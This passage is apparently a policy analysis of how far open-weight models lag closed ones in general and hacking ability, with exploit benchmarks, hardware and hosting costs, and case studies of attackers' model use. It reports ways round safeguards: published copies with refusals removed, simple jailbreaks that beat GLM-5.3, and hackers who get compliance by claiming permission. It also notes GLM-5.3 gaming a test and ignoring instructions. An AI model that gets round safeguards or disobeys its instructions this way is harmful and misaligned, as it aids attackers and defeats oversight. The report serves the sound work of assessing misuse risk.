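A 2026 analysis measured this lag on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. It set score thresholds on each benchmark, mostly five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed some of them 4.3 months later. Across about 110 such intervals, the lag was roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. On both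 kinds, it was smallest around January 2025, when R1 came out, and grew afterward.

The last finding conflicts with the series in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, where the lag was largest just before R1 and then stayed mostly between two and three and a half months. I don't think the available data settle how the lag has changed since early 2025. Its size is less doubtful, because several sources find longer lags on tests other than the popular public ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on the institute's test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, and six to seven months in hacking.

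The measured difference between public and private benchmarks may be somewhat overstated. All three benchmarks that the analysis classed as "reasoning" were private, so the effect of a test's subject is hard to separate from the effect of its secrecy. Some private tests were not fully private, and the known leaks favored closed developers. People who run private tests on Chinese models also often use outside hosts that promise not to keep the questions, and a faulty installation at the host can lower the model's score. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores, so a faulty installation can't account for the PortBench result.

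The measured gap between open-weight and closed models depends heavily on the tests used. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced or upgraded several tests in its main Intelligence Index, so that 60% of the index rested on private questions or withheld answers (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The gap between the best closed model and Kimi K3.1 Pro grew from 3 points to 12. Kimi K3.1 Pro, itself unchanged, scored 55 on the previous version and 46 on the new one, which Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The new version also covers different subjects, so secrecy is probably not the only reason for the drop. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model, 67%, on a test of command-line work, but it scored 34% to the leader's 63% on a test of command-line work for scientific research.

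Moonshot had not yet published the weights when Artificial Analysis announced these results. The best downloadable models that day scored 32, below even Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 36. Moonshot released the weights eight days later, which raised the top score among downloadable models by 14 points, to 46.

### Unreleased models and distillation

Estimates of the lag compare release dates, but closed developers often finish a model long before they release it. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Epoch says its estimates may understate the true gap, partly because closed developers have unreleased models and partly because open-weight models do worse on private tests. Unreleased models matter when comparing what developers know how to build. For judging the value of monitoring, though, the release date is the better measure, since an attacker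 cannot misuse a hosted model that the provider has not released. By the same reasoning, an open-weight model should be dated from when its weights come out, not from when its developer first offers it as a hosted service.

Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, makes the lag harder to interpret. If it gives the open-weight model the same abilities sooner, the shorter measured lag is accurate. But a developer can only collect answers to the questions it thinks to ask. A distilled model might therefore come close to the original on familiar problems and fall well short on unusual ones, and a benchmark made of familiar problems would then understate the lag for unusual work. Daily use gives some reason to suspect such a shortfall, though not necessarily one caused by distillation. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the tests Cloutier and colleagues chose, but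 they still preferred Fable 5 for their own work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it.

### How a constant lag can hide a growing gap

A model four months behind in 2026 is two or three releases behind, compared with about one at most in 2023. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that the leading closed developers released a model every 213 days on average in the first era they define, every 120 days in the second and every 51 days in the third.

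The length of the tasks that models can complete gives a more concrete measure. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, METR reported that time horizons on its tasks, which are largely software work, were doubling about every 3.6 months. If open-weight models follow the same curve some months later, then:

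closed model's time horizon / open-weight model's time horizon = 2^(lag / doubling time)

A lag of four months then means that the closed model can handle tasks about 2.2 times as long, and a lag of eight months about 4.7 times. These figures are illustrative, because they apply lags from general benchmarks to METR's tasks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) made a similar calculation from METR's earlier data and found a lag of 4.4 months but a ratio of only 1.74, because it used a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models. With the faster doubling time, the same lag gives a ratio of 2.3, so the gap in task length can grow by a third even if the lag doesn't change.

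Even if time horizons double at a steady rate and open-weight models stay the same number of months behind closed ones, the difference in hours keeps growing. Suppose the best closed model has a time horizon of 24 hours and the best open-weight model, four months behind, has one of about 11 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, one doubling later they are 48 and about 22 hours, and the difference has grown from about 13 hours to 26.

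This calculation's weak point is its assumption that both kinds of model improve at the same rate. Mozilla estimated that open-weight models' horizons were doubling every 3.9 months, faster than those of closed models. If both rates had continued, open-weight models would have caught up in under a year. METR has since estimated that the leading models' horizons are doubling faster than either rate, which makes this look less likely.

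How much an attacker loses by switching to an open-weight model depends on the length of the job. If a closed model has a time horizon of 24 hours, an open-weight model four months behind would have a horizon of about 11 hours, and one eight months behind would have a horizon of about five. Either could probably do a job that would take a skilled person one hour. On an eight-hour job, the model four months behind would succeed more often than not and the model eight months behind would usually fail, so it matters a great deal whether the public or the private benchmarks are more accurate.

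## How far do open-weight models trail in hacking?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking. But closed models improved so sharply in spring 2026 that an open-weight model four months behind could score less than half as high on a test. The lag also no longer offers much protection against at least one serious attack, because researchers have already carried it out with an open-weight model.

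### Short tasks and a long intrusion

In mid-2026, AISI tested two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks. Each task tests a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or solving a problem in cryptography. Eighteen need a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 suit someone with three to ten, and eight suit someone with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per attempt.

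GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. GLM-5.2 performed similarly to the closed models at all four difficulty levels, so its average did not hide weaker results on hard tasks. But the hardest level had only eight tasks, so the test could have missed a real difference there.

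AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated break-in to a company network of about 20 computers. The attacker starts with a foothold in the network and must complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking even when new, so DeepSeek lagged by more than seven months on this test.

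AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 found lags of six to ten months. Since then, the lag has clearly shrunk on the short tasks, but the 2026 lags on the intrusion are similar to those found in 2025.

AISI treats the intrusion result as weaker evidence, partly because it has few simulated networks. It also can't tell whether a run stalls because the model lacks the knowledge to carry out the next step or because it loses track of a long plan.

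A second evaluation suggests that GLM-5.2's problem was mostly with carrying out a long plan. The security company Irregular ran the model on its own attack scenarios, each with several stages that depend on one another. According to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), GLM-5.2 showed about as much technical depth on self-contained tasks as GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but completed none of the scenarios. It often finished scouting the target, or an early stage of the attack, and then failed to build on that progress. An expert who can plan the attack and give the model one piece at a time would therefore lose less by switching to GLM-5.2 than a beginner who needs the model to do everything.

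AISI thinks its figures slightly understate what the open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to adapt its setup to them. It also warns against extrapolating from the result. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the closed models of February 2026, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made their large jump in April, and open-weight developers might take much longer to match it.

### Has an open-weight model matched the spring jump?

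Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, in August 2026. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the company started from the same base model and credits the whole improvement to post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from its main body of text. After two months of that work, Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, as 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

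Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model completed three of them at least once. According to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the scenarios draw on real incidents and require the model to choose a route, coordinate steps across several machines and recover when an approach fails. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but a scenario counted as completed even if the model failed it on most attempts. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, though the two sets of scenarios were not identical.

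Estimates of GLM-5.3's lag differ. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's report for Epoch AI, found that it scored where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, estimated a lag of about four months, AsiaOne reports. Counting back from August, a four-month lag reaches April 2026, when Mythos Preview appeared, while a lag of six or seven months reaches January or February, before the jump.

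Anthropic's test supports the shorter lag. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares how well GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview build exploits (code that turns a software flaw into an attack) without human help. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). The difference could easily be due to chance.

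Most of the roughly fifteen benchmarks in Epoch AI's hacking index measure exploit building, as Anthropic's test does, so a difference in what they measure probably does not explain why their results disagree. A single test can happen to suit one model, and an index averages out some of that luck, so Epoch's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag is probably the better guide for attackers in general. But someone who needs only the kind of exploit that Anthropic tested may find GLM-5.3 almost as useful as Mythos Preview.

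By August, Mythos Preview was no longer the leading model. GLM-5.3 trailed two newer closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on ExploitBench, which tests exploit building on 41 known flaws in Chrome's software. Z.ai published these results itself, and Axios reported them in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July, falls between the two GLM models. In "The Last Ones", UK AISI / CAISI found that it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. They had less evidence about its overall hacking ability than about other models', because they had to estimate it from ExploitBench alone. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) say in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, may be better than GLM-5.3 at building exploits, judging by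 Moonshot's own benchmark results. Moonshot says it removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training data.

### Why a short lag can go with a large difference in score

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier, but well behind the best closed models at the time. The table gives the scores in percent, with each model's odds of success relative to GLM-5.2's in brackets.

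| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 (2.3 times) | 48.4 (1.4 times) |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 (2.5 times) | 70.5 (3.7 times) |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 (4.9 times) | 65.6 (2.9 times) |

For each flaw in ExploitBench, the model receives the faulty software and its fix, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI counts how many of 16 milestones the exploit reaches, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. CTF-Archive has 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges, security puzzles in which the solver must break into something to retrieve hidden text.

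GLM-5.2 scored little more than a third as high on ExploitBench as Mythos Preview, which was only about two months older. Although both hacking tests are public, contamination does not obviously explain the size of this gap, because the odds on ExploitBench differ almost as much as they did on PortBench, CAISI's private programming test.

As with general ability, how much hacking ability an attacker loses by switching to an open-weight model depends on how fast closed models have been improving, as well as on the lag in months. If the open-weight model is four months behind, the attacker loses four points on a test where closed models gain one point a month, and forty points where they gain ten. Closed models improved very quickly between February and April 2026.

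The gap in scores then grew, even though open-weight models also improved. In late July, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* (2026). That gap of 44 points compares with 36 between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview in CAISI's report. The two evaluations are not perfectly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored about three points higher in the later one, but that discrepancy is too small to explain the American models' rise.

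Measuring hacking ability by the length of the tasks that models can handle gives a similar result. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

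Combining these rates with AISI's lags gives a rough estimate of how the gap has changed. If the doubling time is eight months, a lag of six to ten months means that the best closed model can handle tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as the best open-weight model can. If it is 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. Open-weight models may therefore trail by fewer months than before without having come any closer in the length of attack they can manage.

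The Decoder reports that another group, Lyptus Research, found that the length of hacking tasks AI models can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open models lag closed ones by about 5.7 months. By those figures, an attacker who switches to an open model is limited to tasks half as long. The best closed models in that study could handle tasks of roughly three hours.

An attacker may make up some of the loss by letting the weaker model work for longer. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex went from tasks of 3.1 hours to tasks of 10.5 hours when its limit rose from two million tokens to ten million. If open-weight models benefit as much, five times the tokens would more than make up for one doubling in task length. Users of closed models can use more tokens too. When AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per task, each open-weight model still matched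 the same closed models as before. But an attacker with a particular job in mind still benefits if the extra tokens let the weaker model complete it.

### What an open-weight model can already do

Mozilla publishes repairs to the code of its web browser, Firefox, before it ships them to the browser's roughly 200 million users. For a while, anyone can study the repair for a flaw that users' copies still have. Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could turn such repairs into working exploits before the updates arrived.

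GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for all six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26, 2026. In the test setup, visiting the attacker's web page let the attacker read a file on the visitor's computer. Ament and colleagues report that each exploit cost about $1,000 in computing. They gave the model up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12.

The $1,000 excludes setup costs. The team spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, including preliminary tests and a realistic environment for running the attacks. The first criminal to try this would have to pay some of that cost, though others could reuse the tools if somebody shared them. The attacks on the most recent versions also depended on a second flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed, so future attacks should be harder.

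Memorization is a less likely explanation here than in many benchmark results, because GLM-5.3 is unlikely to have trained on repairs that Mozilla was still preparing to ship weeks after the model's release. The model may well have memorized older Firefox code, though. Pogorelec reports that Irregular examined runs in which GLM-5.3 had found flaws planted in open-source code, and that code memorized from training had contributed in roughly 80% of them. In separate tests, the model kept using memorized code after Irregular had told it not to.

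The team spent about another $100,000 on Google's Chrome, but the same approach failed there. Ament and colleagues caution that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. For now, losing access to a closed model may stop an attacker targeting Chrome, but not one who wants to exploit Firefox in the days before an update.

Even against Firefox, a closed model could be worth more to an attacker if it works faster. Mozilla now ships updates every week, so an exploit built in 12 hours is useful for longer than one built in 48.

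The Firefox experiments also suggest that companies hosting open-weight models may fail to stop attackers. The researchers used GLM-5.3 through providers' servers, where the providers could in principle have noticed what they were doing. Apart from presenting the work as a security exercise, the researchers behaved as a real attacker would, and no provider, including Z.ai, blocked or refused any of it.

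UK AISI and CAISI reached a similar conclusion about small company networks. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, so they judged that it could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

Open-weight models can also find new flaws, but it is hard to say how many. Axios reports that Z.ai claims its GLM models have found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Such counts depend on how carefully people check the results. noze cites the paper behind the hacking benchmark CyberGym, in which 759 crashes led to only nine confirmed zero-days (flaws the software's makers did not yet know about).

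### Defended networks

None of these tests shows whether an open-weight model could break into a well-defended company. "The Last Ones" has no active defenders or security software, a route to the goal always exists, and the model starts inside the network. A real intruder first has to find a way in, which may not lead to the goal.

A simulation without defenders can't show whether closed models can get past a good security team that would stop open-weight ones, so it's hard to say how much monitoring helps the organizations with the best defenses.

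The simulations are also becoming too easy. The Decoder reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos has completed all of AISI's. Once closed models finish all 32 steps of "The Last Ones" every time, open-weight models will seem to catch up on that test even if the real gap stays the same or grows.

By October 6, 2026, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Blanco cites. This suggests that a capability seen in tests doesn't immediately lead to damage, but the evidence is weak because investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, especially if the attacker ran it locally.

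## What can an attacker run without a provider watching?

The best open-weight models are free to download but too large to run without data-center chips. An attacker can rent the chips or pay a company that already runs the model, but either way another company might notice. An attacker with one gaming graphics card has to use much smaller models, which in August 2025 trailed the best closed models by six to twelve months on standard benchmarks.

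### One gaming card

A graphics card runs a model quickly only if its memory can hold all the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. The memory needed is:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

At full precision, each parameter usually takes 16 bits, or two bytes. Rounding the parameters to 8 or 4 bits shrinks the model but makes it somewhat less accurate. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes of memory. A model with 32 billion parameters needs 64 gigabytes at 16 bits, 32 at 8 bits and 16 at 4 bits, so only the 4-bit version leaves room for the text the model is working on.

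In August 2025, Epoch AI found that this one card, which then cost under $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best from six to twelve months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% on the science test GPQA Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% seven months earlier.

Epoch warns that the lag may be longer in practice, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. In its data, Microsoft's small Phi 4, released in December 2024, was only three months behind the closed models on GPQA Diamond. But on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, it scored below the GPT-4 of June 2023, which was 18 months older. Phi 4 is an extreme example, but Alibaba's best small model of July 2025 was still about eight months behind on both measures.

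Epoch's list of research on open-weight models includes no newer estimate for consumer hardware. Small models and the best closed models have both improved since August 2025, and the comparison mostly used tests that required short answers rather than long pieces of work. If the lag is still six to twelve months, and the length of task that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimated, the best closed models can handle tasks about three to ten times as long as a model on a gaming card can.

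### Data-center hardware

Kimi K3, the Moonshot model that UK AISI and CAISI tested in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost 90 times as many as EXAONE 4.0. The table gives the memory needed for its weights and the fewest Nvidia data-center chips that could hold them. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory and a B300 has 288.

| Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights | H200 chips | B300 chips |
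|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.6 terabytes | 40 | 20 |
| 8 | 2.8 terabytes | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 1.4 terabytes | 10 | 5 |

In practice the model needs more chips than this, because they also have to store the text it is processing. Even at 4 bits, the weights alone would fill 44 gaming cards.

Rounding a model's weights to 8 bits seems to reduce its accuracy only a little. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it downloaded the weights and ran the 8-bit version on cloud servers with H200, B200 and B300 chips. It chose that version because Z.ai appears to serve it to its own customers, and it reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. Rounding to 4 bits can reduce accuracy more, unless the developer trained the model to work at 4 bits.

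An attacker could do what CAISI did. Buying the chips would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but an attacker could rent them with only a cloud account, a way to pay and enough skill to spread one model across many chips.

An attacker can run large models on hardware between a gaming card and a rack of servers. A 400-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes 200 gigabytes, which fits on three workstation cards with 96 gigabytes each. An attacker can also keep most of a model in a computer's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper, but the model runs slowly. At ten words or word fragments a second, it would take more than a day to write a million of them. That might be fast enough for drafting a batch of fraudulent emails, but not for a break-in that the victim could notice and stop.

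### What an attack costs to run

In AISI's cost comparison of its simulated network break-ins, one run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 on either Claude Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) similarly puts the cost of running GLM-5.2 at roughly half that of competing closed models.

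An attacker could buy 71 runs on DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one on Opus, but the extra runs don't help if DeepSeek gets stuck at the same step every time. AISI therefore also compared costs on short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker may save money by switching to the weaker model for work it can do reliably.

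These are all prices that developers advertise for their own hosted services. Z.ai or DeepSeek receives every request sent to those services, so these are not the costs of running a model locally. AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts and notes that real costs may vary.

A single attack can cost much more on rented chips than on a hosted model, because a host shares its chips among many customers while a renter pays for every hour. Suppose an attacker rents 16 H200 chips, enough to run Kimi K3 at 4 bits, at an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour. A ten-hour attack would cost $480. If the same chips can handle ten attacks at once without slowing down much, each attack costs $48, similar to AISI's runs on hosted models. Renting therefore suits a group with a steady supply of targets better than someone with only one.

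An attacker who already owns a gaming card pays only for electricity, which comes to a few dollars for a full day's use. Even the $480 would hardly deter a gang that extorts companies, though it might deter a teenager.

### Ready-made models that do not refuse

Developers train most open-weight models to refuse some harmful requests. According to WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, removing that training used to take time and deep expertise, but recent methods have made it much easier. Most attackers don't have to do it themselves, because other people publish altered copies. WNYC counts over 6,000 of them on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 6,500 in July 2026.

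Those totals don't show how capable the altered models are. People often publish the same model in several sizes and formats, and many copies are of small models that suit consumer hardware. Altered versions of the strongest models also exist, which matters more to an attacker than the total number of copies. Stokel-Walker found copies of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 that their publishers advertise as unrestricted. One GLM-5.3 copy refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests, according to its publisher.

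Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed to gain unauthorized access to computers or write malicious code. In early October 2026, the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its publisher had marketed for cyberattacks. It left up other models by the same publisher and did not tell Stokel-Walker why. An altered model is not necessarily meant for crime. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that the tool simply makes a model answer questions, and security researchers have legitimate uses for a model that will write attack code. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, says determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that distributing altered copies to everyone goes further.

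An altered copy may not help a hacker much, because the original refuses so little. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests with a plainly malicious purpose, but it never refused on ten exploit-building tasks that did not mention such a purpose. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but a few repeated attempts got past the refusals. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells those Claude models, so it has an interest in the comparison, but CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did little to stop exploit building.

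Altered copies probably matter more for people who would otherwise give up after a refusal. They can download a small altered model and run it on a gaming computer with free software. Hardware is still a barrier to using an altered GLM-5.3, unless somebody else runs the model for them.

### What hosts and cloud companies can see

Some companies sell access to hosted models with their refusals removed. One host, on a home page titled *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, offers GLM-5.3 this way and promises "zero retention by default". It markets the service to companies that test their own security, moderate online content or work for the military. The page also offers rules and audits, but these are for customers to control their own staff, not for the host to check its customers. An attacker using a service like this needs only a way to pay, not the hardware or skill to run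 the model themselves.

Any host could monitor its customers, since every request passes through its servers. A host that promises not to store requests can still check each one as it arrives, but it can't later search a month of requests for a pattern or give them to the police. Together AI and Fireworks both let customers use models without having their prompts stored. No host stopped Epoch's researchers from building their Firefox exploits.

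A cloud company that rents out computers sees much less. It knows who pays the bill, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, and it may receive complaints if one of its machines attacks somebody. It doesn't normally see the prompts, because they stay inside the rented machine. Banks and hospitals rent the same machines and would be unlikely to accept the company looking inside to read prompts. A company training a medical model and a gang running GLM-5.3 may look alike from the outside, as both use many chips for many hours. The cloud company can therefore probably help most by checking who its customers are, though criminals can get around that with stolen accounts.

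If investigators trace an attack to a rented cloud machine, the cloud company's billing records may lead them to a suspect, even though nobody has a record of what the suspect asked the model to do. An attacker who owns the hardware leaves no such billing records.

### The gap for each kind of attacker

| What the attacker has | Best model within reach | Lag behind the best closed models | Who else could notice |
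|---|---|---|---|
| A gaming card and basic computer skills | A small model, often available without refusals | 6 to 12 months on benchmarks in August 2025, probably more in practice | Nobody |
| Money to rent chips and the skill to use them | The leading open-weight models | About 4 months in general ability, 4 to 7 in hacking | The cloud company, mainly from billing records |
| Only a means of payment | The same models, run by a host | The same | The host, which could read every request |

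The lag in the first row could matter a great deal for hacking, because closed models got much better at it in April 2026. As of December 2026, a model can have matched that improvement only if it is no more than about eight months behind the leaders. The evidence is mixed on whether even GLM-5.3 has matched it, and a model small enough for a gaming card would have to do at least as well as GLM-5.3 with far fewer parameters. It seems unlikely that any has so far, though nobody has published a test that would settle the question.

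A ban by a hosted model's provider therefore has the most effect on a hacker who has only a gaming card and won't pay for anything else. But that hacker can regain most of the lost ability by opening an account with a host that doesn't monitor its customers. In the earlier formula, the capability gap g is large while the hacker insists on a model that nobody can watch, and shrinks once the hacker trusts a host not to look.

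## Which models do attackers use?

Most attackers whose choice of model is known used a hosted one. Hackers who left their prompts behind mostly used closed models. Chinese state-linked groups and many novice malware writers seem to favor DeepSeek, whose weights anyone can download, but the best-documented of these users ran it on the developer's servers. Attackers also buy, steal and hijack access to models, which they would have less reason to do if free weights met all their needs. But hosted use is much easier to detect than local use, so nobody knows what share of attackers runs models locally.

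### What providers' reports and prompt logs can show

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish reports on the misuse of their own models. These reports can show in detail that an attacker used a hosted model, but they reveal little about what share of attacks use local models. They also cover only the misuse that the company caught. Google Cloud's threat report offers some evidence of demand for hosted models. It describes attackers who use specialized software and automated sign-ups to get anonymous access to premium models and avoid usage limits. These attackers evidently want more from hosted models than an ordinary free account gives them.

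Coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex keep a log of prompts on the user's machine, and some hackers accidentally exposed theirs online. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, read these logs, and Biasini (2026) describes their contents in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* The models they used were mostly closed, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

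The hackers spoke several languages and differed widely in skill. A French speaker used AI to build a system for stealing passwords and source code, aimed it at 9,180 internet-facing computers and collected data from 54 targets. A Turkish speaker had up to 582 hijacked machines mining cryptocurrency at once and used AI to manage servers, though the logs do not show that AI built the mining tools. A Chinese speaker's AI assistant carried out more than 4,200 actions in two long sessions, mostly computer commands. That hacker was trying, among other things, to use hosted AI models beyond the account's quota. A Spanish speaker switched to an "uncensored" model after the first one refused, but Biasini does not say which model it was or where it ran.

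Talos could study these people because cloud-based tools leave logs. A hacker who types prompts into a local model may leave no comparable file, or one the researchers were not looking for. The sample also consists of people careless enough to expose their files, so it probably includes few members of disciplined state groups. The name of the tool does not always identify the model, since some coding tools work with models from several developers.

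The logs help explain why these hackers stayed with hosted models. Biasini found that most of them could get a model to comply without sophisticated techniques, often just by saying they had permission. An attacker whose requests are rarely refused has little reason to switch to a weaker model. The hackers in this sample therefore preferred closed models partly because providers enforced their rules lightly, and stricter enforcement might end that preference.

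### Did the DeepSeek users run it locally?

In August 2026, the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 reported that hacking groups linked to the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and malware development. According to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs showing that the groups used DeepSeek throughout their operations. Grimfengxi used it to write exploits, and Teleboyi used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. A third group, Huapi, attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was probably DeepSeek. The researchers could not always tell which model a group had used.

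The timing does not prove that AI caused the increase. Twice as many attacks also does not mean twice as much damage, especially if attackers mainly used AI to automate tedious work.

TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, says Chinese hackers like DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful and does little to prevent hacking. He says they also want Western models, but bypassing those models' safeguards takes much more effort. So they may not think DeepSeek is the best model. If they use DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did poorly in AISI's long intrusion test, they are giving up a lot of capability for fewer refusals and a lower price.

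Some Chinese hackers do make the effort to use American models. NDTV reports that a group called Slime22 used Claude Code to move through a Taiwanese technology company's systems after posing as an engineer testing their security. A startup of about ten people, which sold hacking software to at least four groups, used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. Anthropic has also described Chinese state-backed hackers who used Claude Code against 30 organizations in September 2025. But Anthropic can observe only the use of Claude, whereas TeamT5 can identify any model that left traces in the scripts and logs it recovers. TeamT5's findings are therefore a better guide to which models these groups use most, though they come from a single firm.

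NDTV's account doesn't make clear whether the groups ran DeepSeek themselves. The researchers attribute the model's popularity partly to how easily hackers can customize it, which would be a reason to download the weights. They also mention its low running cost, but DeepSeek's own API is very cheap too, so that fits hosted use just as well. TeamT5 had recorded no incident involving the stronger Kimi K3, which it believes costs hackers too much to run. But Kimi K3 was only about a month old, so price may not be the reason.

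In another case, the hacker's own files show which model was used. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking hacker in Zhuhai, in southern China. The hacker had connected DeepSeek to Hermes Agent, a program that lets a model carry out tasks on a computer, and sent it instructions through the messaging service Telegram. Hermes Agent then accidentally exposed the hacker's whole working directory on the open internet, including configuration files and command history.

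The agent that ran the automated attacks was configured to send its requests to DeepSeek's own API, so DeepSeek could have closed the account. The hacker had also set up four other Chinese models (Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax) through Alibaba's hosted service, and reached Claude and GPT-5.4 through an intermediary that made the requests harder to trace. The recovered settings show only hosted access, even for models whose weights the hacker could have downloaded.

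These automated attacks failed. In a May 2026 session, the agent could not break into one product, so it looked for a more widely used one and chose a product with about 647,000 installations worldwide, but it could not break into that either. Working by hand, the hacker stole data from three organizations and ran commands on 11 systems. Unit 42 attributes the agent's failures to the targets' settings rather than to the model, but the case does not show that DeepSeek helped this hacker much.

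Unit 42 concludes that the hacker chose the most permissive model available, but its evidence about the alternatives is incomplete. The Claude Code history had ten entries, none of which involved an attack. The Codex logs were missing, although the hacker had given Codex full access to the directories used to develop exploits. OpenAI told Unit 42 that it had refused requests and disabled an account it believes was connected to the campaign.

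Arctic Wolf, another security company, studied finished malware instead of attackers' computers. Between February 2025 and February 2026, it collected 22,331 files that showed signs of AI involvement. Its researchers examined a subset by hand, and more than half of those files had names beginning with "deepseek_". Some also contained citation markers like those DeepSeek inserts when it searches the web. Those markers probably came from DeepSeek's hosted chat service, because a downloaded model cannot search the web unless the user connects it to a search tool.

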